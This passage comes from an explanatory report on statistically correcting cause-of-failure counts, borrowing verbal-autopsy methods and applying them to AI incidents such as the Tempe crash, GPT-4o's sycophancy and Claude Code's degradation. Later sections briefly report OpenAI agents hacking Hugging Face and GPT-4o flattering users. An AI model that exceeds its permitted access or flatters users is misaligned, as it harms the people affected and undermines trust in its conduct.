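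*VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that does the full calculation. The software can start by assuming that the true fractions resemble the uncorrected ones. With three causes, the standard setting gives this assumption about as much weight as 12 incidents with confirmed causes. This makes the results more stable, but when data are scarce it pulls them towards figures that the analyst already knows are biased. Another option mixes the estimated matrix with a perfect coder's matrix to avoid an impossible answer. In the AI example, about 2% of the perfect matrix would be enough, and the corrected fractions would be roughly 0%, 30% and 70%.

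By default, the software does not correct any label that the coder uses at nearly the same rate for every true cause. It also skips "other", because the deaths that a program puts there may have different causes from those that an expert panel puts there. This can leave much of the data uncorrected. In one Ethiopian study that Pramanik and colleagues use as an illustration, InterVA had put 95 of 190 newborn deaths under "other". Calibration raised the number of pneumonia deaths from 34 to 53 but left those 95 unchanged.

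Calibration can also combine several coders by estimating a single set of true fractions that explains all their totals. This is most useful when one coder can separate two causes that another confuses. The software accepts a matrix for any coder that picks from a fixed list, so it could correct a language model's totals for AI incidents if somebody had measured the model's errors.

Gilbert and colleagues extended the method to deaths with more than one cause. If the expert panel names one condition as the underlying cause and another as the immediate cause, each is counted as half a death. They also used a program's probabilities instead of only its top choice, so a death with a 60% probability of pneumonia adds 0.6 to the pneumonia total. Otherwise, a disease that resembles a more common one might never be the top choice for any death, and its estimated share would be zero. An AI incident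 with two contributing faults could be split in the same way.

### Too many errors to measure

A list of *C* causes requires *C*² misclassification rates. Fiksel and colleagues note that 30 causes would require 900 rates, but they had reference causes for only 614 newborns and 426 older children. They therefore merged the causes into five groups for newborns and seven for children. A health ministry can learn how many newborns die of infections from the corrected figures, but not how many die of tetanus.

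Even five groups can be too many. Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices*, divided 570 newborn deaths by country, true cause and assigned cause. Of the possible combinations, 32% had no deaths and 75% had six or fewer.

Their solution starts by assuming that a coder recognises each true cause with some probability, which they call intrinsic accuracy. Otherwise, the coder picks a label according to fixed preferences, or "pull", that do not depend on the true cause. The invented AI coder fits these assumptions exactly. It recognises any cause 30% of the time, and otherwise chooses model error with probability 57%, faulty instructions with 29% and faulty integration with 14%. It therefore labels 70% of model errors correctly (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.57), but more than half of those correct labels come from its pull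 towards that label.

This description needs only 2*C* − 1 numbers, compared with *C*² − *C* for an unrestricted matrix whose rows add up to 1. For the 46 specific factors in Ezell and colleagues' list of causes for AI agents, that would be 91 numbers instead of 2,070. But fixed preferences cannot represent coders who confuse particular pairs of causes, as language models did with data tampering and weaknesses in data storage. Pramanik and colleagues' full model therefore departs from the simple description where there are enough reference cases to justify it.

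### Newborn deaths in Mozambique

Pramanik and colleagues later applied this approach to deaths investigated by CHAMPS, the network that uses tissue samples to find causes of child deaths. They tested InterVA, InSilicoVA and EAVA, a program that checks expert rules in a fixed order. Depending on the program, 62% to 85% of newborn deaths from prematurity received the right label, but only 12% to 22% of those from sepsis, meningitis and similar infections did. The programs attributed 31% to 44% of these infection deaths to prematurity.

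The error rates differed between countries. EAVA correctly labelled 6% of the infection deaths in South Africa and 31% of those in Kenya. It missed many of these deaths partly because sepsis comes near the end of its rules, and it assigns an earlier cause if the interview fits that too. Of 61 newborns who had died of infections, 37 met EAVA's criteria for sepsis, but it labelled only two of them as sepsis.

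Gaps in the interviews caused other errors. EAVA cannot identify birth asphyxia without a record of how soon the baby first cried. Among deaths from complications during birth, that answer was missing for 7 of 20 in Kenya and 11 of 17 in South Africa, and EAVA was more likely to give prematurity as the cause in those countries. A misclassification matrix therefore reflects both how well interviewers did their work and how the program operates.

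Separate matrices for each country came 34% to 38% closer to the observed error rates for newborns than a single matrix for all countries. A more flexible model nearly always fits the data it was fitted to better, so the closer fit alone doesn't show that the corrected totals are more accurate.

Pramanik and colleagues then used the Mozambican matrices to correct the totals for 1,192 newborn deaths from a national survey. The table gives the combined results for the three programs.

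| Cause of newborn death | Before calibration | After calibration | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, meningitis and other infections | 26% | 58% | 47% to 68% |
| Complications during birth | 25% | 13% | 6% to 22% |
| Prematurity | 29% | 12% | 6% to 18% |

Prematurity went from being the most common cause to accounting for about one death in eight. For children aged one month to five years, calibration raised malaria's share and lowered pneumonia's, but most of the credible intervals included the uncorrected figures.

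Nobody knows the true fractions for Mozambique, so the evidence that calibration improved the estimates is indirect. Fiksel and colleagues had earlier reached similar results, attributing 62% of newborn deaths to infections (including pneumonia) and 8% to prematurity. But they used earlier data from the same survey and the same network, so the two studies could share the same errors. They also found that the calibrated model fit the survey and the reference cases together better than the uncalibrated one did. A better fit was almost certain, because the uncalibrated model assumes that the programs make no mistakes, and the reference cases contain many. The better fit doesn't show that the programs make the same mistakes in Mozambican villages as in the hospitals where CHAMPS collected its cases.

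Errors in the reference causes, which tissue sampling does not eliminate, also pass into the corrected totals.

### Totals without individual causes

King and Lu go further and estimate cause fractions without assigning a cause to any individual death. They replace the coder's labels with the symptoms that families report. In the two-disease district from earlier, 27% of malaria deaths and 72% of pneumonia deaths involve both fever and cough. Suppose researchers learn these percentages at a hospital, then find that 45% of bereaved families in a village report both symptoms. If malaria's share of the village's deaths is *x*, then:

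0.27*x* + 0.72(1 − *x*) = 0.45

The solution is *x* = 0.60, the correct share. Even the best possible coder would get only 78% of the individual deaths right from the same two symptoms.

With more symptoms, the method uses every combination of answers, or symptom profile. If *S* stands for the profile and *D* for the cause of death, the equation is:

P(*S*) = P(*S*|*D*) P(*D*)

It has the same form as the calibration equation. P(*S*) is the share of families who report each profile, P(*S*|*D*) is a table of how often each cause produces each profile, and P(*D*) is the list of cause fractions. Longer questionnaires are a practical problem because 56 yes-or-no questions have more than 72 quadrillion possible profiles, most of which never occur. King and Lu therefore pick a small random set of symptoms, solve the equation for those, repeat with other sets and average the results. They restrict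 the solutions to fractions that are not negative and add up to 1.

The method assumes that each disease produces the same reported symptoms in the hospital and in the village. King and Lu argue that this is more natural than assuming, as many programs do, that a given set of symptoms points to the same disease in both places. Malaria may cause fever equally often everywhere, but a fever is more likely to mean malaria where malaria is common. Their assumption can still fail, because hospital care can change both a patient's symptoms and what relatives notice. Researchers can leave out the symptoms they suspect are affected.

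King and Lu tested the method on 2,822 hospital deaths in Chinese cities. They also tested it in Tanzania, using 1,261 hospital deaths to estimate the causes of 282 deaths in the general population. The estimates were close to the known fractions in both countries, but somewhat less close when the two groups of deaths came from different places than when a random split made them similar. The Tanzanian test is more relevant to deaths at home, but 282 deaths across 13 causes are too few to reveal moderate errors. In the later Indian trial by Jha and colleagues, the method's totals for adults differed more from the physicians' totals than any other program's did.

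In *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Hopkins and King (2010) applied the idea to text, with words in place of symptoms. They observed that most automated methods aim to classify individual documents, while social scientists usually want to know the proportion of documents in each category. Suppose the word "update" appears in 50% of articles about integration faults and 10% of articles about other failures. If 30% of new articles contain the word, half of all the new articles are about integration faults (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30).

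People can usually create the reference set for such a study by reading some of the documents and judging, for instance, whether a blog post supports a politician. Judging technical causes this way would only reproduce the journalists' explanations, so the reference set would have to consist of articles about incidents whose causes someone had confirmed from the system's records.

*An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* identifies two further weaknesses. The estimates become less accurate if language changes meaning between the reference texts and the new ones, or if texts in different categories use very similar language. Both are likely with AI incidents. Journalists now write "hallucination" for errors they would have described differently ten years ago, and an article about a wrong answer may read the same whether the fault lay in the model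 or in the data it received.

### Correcting with a random sample

If analysts can establish the true causes of a random sample of the incidents they are studying, they don't need to invert a matrix. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the sample to measure how far off the coder's totals are. In its simplest form, for the share due to one cause:

corrected share = coded share in the unconfirmed incidents + (true share in the sample − coded share in the sample)

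Suppose a coder attributes 46% of 1,000 incidents to model error. Investigators confirm the causes of another 100, chosen at random, and find that 21% were model errors, while the coder had attributed 45% of them to model error. The corrected share is 46% + (21% − 45%), or 22%.

An improved version multiplies the coder's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on how informative the coder is. A weight of 0 means using only the confirmed cases. For the poor coder in the AI example, the simple formula would have a standard error of about 5.8 percentage points, compared with 4.0 points from the 100 confirmed cases alone. The best weight, about 0.2, reduces the standard error to 3.9 points, so the 1,000 coded incidents add almost no precision.

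*From Narratives to Numbers* (Fan, Visokay and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to verbal autopsy narratives. The researchers grouped the PHMRC deaths, which have reference causes, into five broad categories. They trained several simple programs on five of the six sites and had them code the narratives from the sixth. GPT-4, an older language model, coded the same narratives without special training. The researchers then kept the reference causes for 20% of the deaths at the sixth site and hid the rest. They wanted to measure how the cause of death varied with age, not simply the share of deaths from each cause.

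In Uttar Pradesh, the site Fan and colleagues report in detail, GPT-4 was the most accurate coder, at 75%. Treating the coders' answers as true gave misleading results for some of the programs. After correction, the estimates were close to those from the full set of true causes, whichever coder supplied the answers. They conclude that a small amount of relevant, high-quality data is essential however good the coder is. Their test was favourable because the 20% came from the same site as the deaths they were studying.

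Calibration works if the coder makes the same kinds of errors on the reference cases and the new ones, even when the mix of causes differs. The simple formula for prediction-powered inference also requires the mix to be the same. That requirement is not met if, for example, analysts confirm a sample in a year when the true fractions of the causes are 20%, 30% and 50%, then apply the correction to a later year when they are 60%, 30% and 10%.

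| Cause | True share in the later year | Coded share | Corrected with the old sample | Corrected by inverting the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 60% | 58% | 32% | 60% |
| Faulty instructions | 30% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Faulty integration | 10% | 13% | 38% | 10% |

The coder's uncorrected totals happen to be nearly right in the later year, and the old sample makes them much worse.

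### Single incidents, unreported incidents and unlike incidents

At best, these methods improve the odds of correctly guessing what caused a particular failure, but they cannot establish the cause. In the AI example, 46 of every 100 incidents are coded as model errors. Of those 46, only 14 are model errors, while 12 come from faulty instructions and 20 from faulty integration. The best guess for an incident coded as a model error is therefore faulty integration. Relabelling all 46 as faulty integration would raise the coder's accuracy from 49% to 55%, but it would leave no incidents attributed to model error.

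King and Lu used corrected fractions in a similar way on simulated data, which raised the share of individual cases coded correctly from 40.5% to 59.8%. They designed the simulation to satisfy their method's assumptions and violate those of the standard program they compared it with.

A correction also applies only to the incidents that someone coded, so even a perfect one cannot adjust for the press reporting some kinds of failure more readily than others.

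The most serious risk is using a matrix from cases unlike the ones being corrected. For example, analysts might measure the AI coder's errors on detailed incident reports, where it identifies 40% of integration faults. The new incidents might come from short news stories, where it identifies only 20% and attributes the additional missed faults to the model.

| Cause | True share | Coded share | Corrected share |
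|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 20% | 56% | 53% |
| Faulty instructions | 30% | 29% | 30% |
| Faulty integration | 50% | 15% | 17% |

The corrected shares are all possible values and add up to 100%, so the analyst has no sign that they are badly wrong. Adding more reference cases with the same kind of detail would only narrow the credible interval around the wrong answer.

Researchers who calibrate verbal autopsies take this risk because they have few alternatives. Fiksel and colleagues left out CHAMPS's South African newborns because many had caught infections in intensive care, and their symptoms might not resemble those of babies who fell ill at home. But the remaining reference cases were also hospital deaths. When Pramanik and colleagues needed to correct physicians' totals from India and Nepal, they had no matrix for physicians, so they used EAVA's, reasoning that the two methods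 work similarly. This cut the number of Indian newborn deaths attributed to pneumonia from 38 to 16. The change could be an improvement, but it assumes that physicians make the same mistakes as EAVA, a program that checks rules in a fixed order.

Nobody seems to have published a misclassification matrix for the technical causes of AI incidents. The obvious reference cases are failures that led to a public investigation, but these probably receive longer and better-sourced news coverage than most. A matrix based on them would then overstate coders' accuracy on ordinary incidents, and the corrected totals would keep part of the original error.

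## AI failures whose causes were later established

To measure coders' errors on AI incidents, researchers would need failures that someone with access to the system's records has explained. Some such failures exist, and comparing their early press coverage with the later findings shows how accurate the first explanations were.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car testing Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The next day the city's police chief, relying on video from the car, told a newspaper that the crash "would have been difficult to avoid" with or without a human driver because Herzberg came out of the shadows. Fortune (2018) reported this along with the chief's conclusion that Uber was probably not at fault. Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology’s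 Blind Spots* instead attributed the crash to the car's sensors, which "apparently did not detect the victim".

Both explanations were wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failures. The fault was in how the software interpreted the sensor data.

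| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
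| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time it predicted a collision, avoiding one would have required harder braking than Uber permitted. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

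A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would have left the car enough room to stop. It was then 74 metres from the point of impact, and stopping from 45 mph takes about 42 metres within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

Scientific American quoted computer scientist Bart Selman, who explained that a car won't react if its sensors detect nothing. That is true, but a car can also fail to react to something it has detected. Another expert, Ragunathan Rajkumar, found the failure puzzling because darkness should not affect radar or lidar (which measures distance with lasers). An outsider with general knowledge could therefore see that the explanation was weak but not identify the right one. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* also raised doubts about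 the lidar and about how closely Uber had monitored the human operator in the driver's seat, and the doubt about monitoring proved justified.

Two months after the crash, Fortune (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that the sensors had detected Herzberg. The full report took 20 months. It gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, and lists Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. A coder who used only the probable cause as a reference would record human error and miss the software faults, which the report describes elsewhere.

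### Two Tesla crashes in Texas

In April 2021, a Tesla hit a tree and burned in Spring, Texas, killing both people inside. Fortune's *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) reported that local authorities were certain nobody had been at the wheel, because of where they found the bodies. It also said that nobody yet knew whether the car's driver-assistance system had been on, but readers could easily have concluded that the car was driving itself.

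Six months later, NTSB (2021) announced that evidence from the steering wheel and the car's event data recorder showed both front seats had been occupied when the car crashed. *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved* (Krisher, 2023) summarises the final report. The driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the crash. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, could not have worked on that street because it had no lane lines. The cruise control would not have exceeded 30 mph there, but the car had reached 67 mph. NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* attributes the crash to speeding and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and sedating antihistamines. The early coverage gave no technical cause and was wrong about the driver, and the investigation found no AI fault.

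A more recent crash is still unresolved. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla left the road in Katy, Texas, and drove into a house, killing a woman inside. In *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into Texas house, woman killed*, Hemingway and Pereira (2026) attributed the claim that the car was in "self-driving mode" to investigators. By 22 June, the story was titled *Tesla allegedly in driver-assist mode crashes into house, woman killed* (2026) and carried a note that ABC News had updated it for clarity. The next day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a statement that the accelerator had been down during and after the crash.

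NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) supports part of each account. The driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. In *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, Condon (2026) reported that this suggested the software was not to blame. That seems likely, but the headline also described a human as steering the car, and the preliminary finding concerns only the accelerator and does not explain why the driver pressed it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so a coder should leave this incident as undetermined for now.

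### Chatbots that got worse

OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering after an update on 25 April 2025. Within days, The Decoder (2025) reported OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes its "early assessment" that several changes had together caused the problem, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI added that these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

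The press was roughly right about GPT-4o, but only because it repeated what OpenAI had told it. Both explanations came from OpenAI, so their similarity is weak evidence that either is correct.

A failure in 2026 is more informative because journalists proposed explanations before the company published its findings. In March and April, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, complained that it had become careless. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) linked the complaints to a lower default "effort" setting, which makes the model reason less. Nolan also reported speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) also suggested that users had grown used to the tool and noticed its flaws more.

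A week after the Axios article, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identified three separate changes.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Early coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Identified it |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Silent |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Appeared too early to cover it |

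One complaint in Nolan's article was a clue to the bug. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set effort to the maximum and still found that the tool ignored instructions and repeated mistakes. A lower default could not have affected someone who had overridden it. The bug fits better because it made the model forgetful and repetitive, though nobody has confirmed that it caused his problems. A careful coder could have inferred that the default setting was not the whole explanation, but probably could not have worked out what else was wrong.

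Anthropic gave the press little help in finding the bug. The company had fixed it six days before the Axios article appeared, but when Axios asked about the complaints, Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post about the effort setting. It may not yet have connected the bug to the complaints.

Axios also reported that an analyst had asked Claude what had happened. Claude replied that Anthropic had reduced the default depth of thinking on every version of the product, including its website. Anthropic's account lists only Claude Code and two related products. A model cannot inspect its developer's records unless someone gives it access, so its explanation of its own failure is also a secondhand account.

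The waiting times matter for anyone collecting reference causes.

| Failure | First finding from system records | Fuller finding | Early coverage of the technical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 2 months | 20 months | Wrong about the sensors |
| Spring | 6 months | 22 months | Silent |
| Katy | 26 days | Still open | Right that the system was on, at first silent on the override |
| GPT-4o | About 4 days | 7 days | Roughly right, from the company |
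| Claude Code | 50 days after the first change | None so far | Right about one fault of three |

The OECD's monitor collects articles for four days after an event, so it would have missed nearly all of these findings. Five cases are far too few to estimate how often the press is right, and these five received unusual attention.

### Who can establish a cause

Accident investigators probably provide the best reference causes. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars lawsuits for damages from using its reports as evidence, so companies risk less by cooperating. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that outside parties are more willing to help because the agency cannot regulate anyone and lets them take part. But its investigators still depend on the company for some evidence. Uber supplied the Tempe data and replayed the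 sensor readings for them, and Tesla is a party to the Katy investigation. The NTSB also investigates only transport accidents. It aims to recommend safety improvements, so it may focus more on causes that somebody can fix.

Regulators can investigate failures too, but a company has good reason to admit as little as possible to an agency that can punish it or seek a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety in the United States, has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology in the past decade, according to Condon. The agency may also concentrate on defects that would justify a recall and examine other causes less closely. Wei and Heim warn that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports because a large number would make the regulators look bad.

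Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents, and witnesses who lie risk punishment. But many cases settle before the evidence becomes public, and a judgment may determine who is liable without identifying the fault. Courts are better at establishing misuse. AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* features the case of a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track people. The officer pleaded guilty to illegally searching police databases for information about romantic rivals and partners. A guilty plea is good evidence of misuse, but it does not prove that the system had no faults.

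Company post-mortems draw on the best evidence but, like companies' statements to the press, may favour the company. After Claude's answers deteriorated in August and September 2025, Anthropic blamed three infrastructure bugs. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that it never reduces quality because of demand and that it does not usually publish so much technical detail. If companies publish such detail mainly when many customers complain, a collection of post-mortems will over-represent faults that customers easily notice.

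A post-mortem can also be accurate but incomplete. Nolan describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD, that dated the start of Claude Code's decline to late February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. Another change may have contributed, or the analysis may be based on a misreading of the data, as the head of Claude Code argued. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for why it lowered the default effort. The company cites slow responses and denies that limited computing power was the reason. Researchers studying technical causes can avoid this dispute by recording what changed but not why.

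In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites xAI's statement that someone had modified the system prompt to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. This explanation is specific and plausible, but it comes only from xAI.

Outside evaluators with access to the records can check a developer's account of a failure. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR published its own report with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning.

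Developers sometimes struggle to find the cause themselves. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the Claude Code complaints from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither internal use nor testing reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from its engineers, and the bug had passed both human and automated code reviews. Confirming it took more than a week. The 2025 bugs had also looked like normal variation in performance at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

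Anthropic found the third fault by removing lines from the system prompt and running a wider set of tests. On one test, the instruction to keep answers short had lowered performance by 3%. This is stronger evidence than matching the dates of complaints to the dates of changes, though it does not show how much of the users' trouble the instruction caused. OpenAI had no result this clear for GPT-4o.

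### What companies have to report

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could eventually help establish the causes of many more failures. Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specifically for general-purpose AI.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to national regulators, but this duty had not yet taken effect. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state and creates a hotline for the public. China's rules concentrate on illegal content. Some industries have their own rules, such as those in the US for crashes involving automated vehicles.

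Reporting an incident may not reveal its cause, because a company may have to report before it finishes investigating, and the government may keep the report confidential. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft EU code of practice called for "root cause analysis" without explaining how companies should do it or what information they should use.

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that reporting systems rarely succeed both at learning from failures and at holding companies accountable. A company that fears a fine is less likely to volunteer an embarrassing fault. US aviation therefore has a voluntary reporting system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. A similar system for AI would probably produce franker accounts of causes, but researchers could not match anonymous reports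 to news coverage.

Listed companies in the United States must also disclose important risks to investors in their filings. *Whose Risks Count?* compared AI incidents with these filings using seven broad types of risk. For 42% of the incidents, the companies involved had not disclosed the relevant type of risk either beforehand or in their next filing. The figure was still 26% when any disclosure of harm from AI was counted. These disclosures show only that a company mentioned a kind of risk, so they are of little use for finding technical causes.

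### Designing a validation study

A validation study would give coders the early reports of incidents whose causes were later established, and count how often the coders named the right cause. Before choosing cases, researchers should decide what evidence is enough to establish a cause, as the PHMRC team did for hospital deaths. The highest level of evidence could require a finding by independent investigators who had examined the system's records, as in Tempe. A second level could cover faults that the company found in its code or isolated with a test, such as those in Claude Code. Company statements without a published test, as with GPT-4o and Grok, would form a third. Reporting the coders' accuracy separately for each level would show whether the weaker evidence changed the results.

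The list of causes should also be final before anyone codes an incident. The cases above suggest six entries.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Error in recognition or prediction | Tempe: the software failed to predict Herzberg's path |
| Training data or feedback | GPT-4o: rewards based on users' ratings |
| Instructions or settings | Grok: a changed system prompt |
| Software around the model | Claude Code: the bug that deleted reasoning |
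| Missing or disabled safeguard | Tempe: emergency braking switched off |
| No technical fault found | Spring: a speeding, impaired driver |

Coders could also answer "undetermined", which the researchers would count separately from wrong answers. Tempe appears under two causes, so the study needs a rule for incidents with several faults. Researchers could count a coder's main answer as right if it matches any confirmed fault, and separately report how many of the faults the coder found. For a misclassification matrix, Tempe could count as half a case under each cause. Because these incidents shaped the list, researchers should use them only to train coders and test accuracy on other incidents.

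Two people would read the final findings and assign reference causes. They would not see the early coverage, so that a journalist's theory could not influence how they interpret an ambiguous official report. The coders would see only the early coverage.

Online articles change after publication, so researchers should use copies of early reports archived before a fixed date. ABC News reworded its story about Katy within two days, and The Decoder added an update to its article on GPT-4o. In the Katy case, coders would have seen the statement about the accelerator if given a week of coverage, but not if given two days. Researchers could test both cut-offs to measure how much the extra days help.

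Coders should also receive about as much information as they would for an ordinary incident. In FAIL, 81% of incidents had only one article, whereas an incident with a public investigation may have hundreds. The researchers could give some coders one randomly chosen article and others the full early coverage. They should also record whether each article stated a cause and whether that cause was correct. This would give the share of incidents for which the press reports the correct cause, which FAIL does not provide.

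### Models that already know the answer

Language models are especially hard to test on these incidents because their training data may include the final findings. Suppose a study has 120 incidents and a model has memorized the causes of 40. If it gets all of those right and correctly infers the causes of 40% of the other 80 from early reports, its measured accuracy is 60% (72 of 120), which overstates its ability to infer causes.

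Removing names and places from the articles makes incidents a little harder to recognise, but a model could probably still identify the Tempe crash from a self-driving test car and a woman pushing a bicycle. Researchers could ask the model for each cause before showing it any articles, then exclude the incidents it gets right. This would remove some incidents whose causes the model remembers, but details in an article might still help it recall others. It would also exclude some lucky guesses, making the remaining incidents slightly harder than average. It is safer to test each model, with web search switched off, only on incidents whose causes became public after its training data ended. Human coders may also remember famous cases, so they should mark any they recognise.

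The best protection against coders remembering the established cause is to have them code incidents as they happen, then wait for the findings. If coders had recorded their answers about Katy on 21 June 2026, researchers could compare them with the NTSB's eventual conclusion. This approach would also show how many incidents never receive a reference cause and how they differ from the rest. Its main drawback is time, since the final reports on Tempe and Spring took nearly two years.

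### How many cases the study needs

The number of confirmed cases of a cause limits the precision of its row in the misclassification matrix. If a coder is right with probability *p*, the standard error of the measured accuracy on *n* independent cases is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

It is largest when *p* is 0.5, so 0.5 is a cautious choice for planning. The ranges below are approximate 95% intervals for a coder who gets half the cases right.

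| Confirmed cases of a cause | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 19% to 81% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 28% to 72% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 40% to 60% |

With six causes, a study with 20 cases of each needs 120 incidents, and one with 50 of each needs 300. The smaller study could estimate overall accuracy to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to learn whether coders are usually right. But it would be too imprecise to correct the totals reliably, because inverting the matrix can greatly magnify small errors in its entries.

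These figures hold only if the cases are independent, but several may come from the same company or even the same post-mortem. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* measures how similar results within a group are. If 50 cases come in groups of five and *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The 50 cases give about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.07 to about 0.09.

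Rare causes are the hardest to study. The AIID's numbering had reached 1697 by September 2026. If one incident in ten had a confirmed cause, which is only a guess, the database would yield about 170 cases. A cause responsible for 5% of them would have eight or nine, so the estimates in its row of the matrix would have a standard error of about 0.17. Researchers could look elsewhere for more cases, since each row needs only incidents with the same true cause, but they could not use a collection chosen this way to estimate how common the cause is.

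Coding incidents as they happen would take longer still. If the AIID kept adding 148 incident numbers every three months, and one in ten were eventually explained, it would supply about 59 usable cases a year. Collecting 120 would take two years and collecting 300 about five, even if all six causes were equally common.

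## Which accuracy limits carry over to AI incidents

No one has yet run a validation study of AI incidents, so the best evidence on how well people infer causes from secondhand accounts comes from research on deaths. Some of its findings arise because a witness sees only the outward signs of a failure, and a coder has to infer the cause from a description of those signs. These findings should apply to software too, if certain premises hold. Other results, such as the physicians' chance-corrected concordance (CCC) of 45%, are specific to the interviews, diseases and places studied.

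### Causes that look the same from outside

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat, when the real limit is 30. The model may have invented the figure, or it may have accurately repeated an outdated policy document that the search software supplied. The customer sees the same false sentence in either case, and so does anyone who reads about it in a newspaper.

Bayes' theorem shows why no reader can do better than the customer:

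odds after reading = odds before reading × P(signs | invented figure) / P(signs | outdated document)

If both faults produce this sentence equally often, the fraction is 1 and the account doesn't change the odds. If invention causes 60% of such errors, the best strategy is to blame invention every time, which will be right 60% of the time.

This assumes that the account contains no evidence that is more common with one fault than the other. The best objection is that most accounts do contain such evidence, or could. For instance, the customer might ask the chatbot the same question in three new conversations. An outdated document should lead to the same wrong limit each time, whereas an invented figure may vary. If the three answers match in 90% of cases with an outdated document and 20% of cases with an invented figure, 100 such incidents divide as follows.

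| Three further answers | Invented figure | Outdated document | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give the same limit | 12 | 36 | Outdated document |
| Give different limits | 48 | 4 | Invented figure |

A coder who knew these rates would now be right about 84 incidents instead of 60. The accuracy limit therefore carries over to AI incidents, but it applies to a particular set of signs, and asking a new question can raise it.

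Summarising an incident can remove details that might have separated its causes, as when a journalist merges users' complaints into one story about a tool getting worse. Claude Code's three faults affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says the combined result "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". Anthropic's earlier infrastructure bugs also had different symptoms, according to InfoQ (2025).

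More capable reviewers help when the evidence is available. Anthropic later had two of its models review the code changes that introduced the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. Given the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. A news story reporting that the chatbot was forgetful would not have given either model enough information to find it.

### Failures with a distinctive sign

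Physicians reading verbal autopsies recognised road deaths far more often than deaths from pneumonia. Investigators should likewise recognise some AI faults more often than others if those faults leave a distinctive sign that witnesses notice and journalists report.

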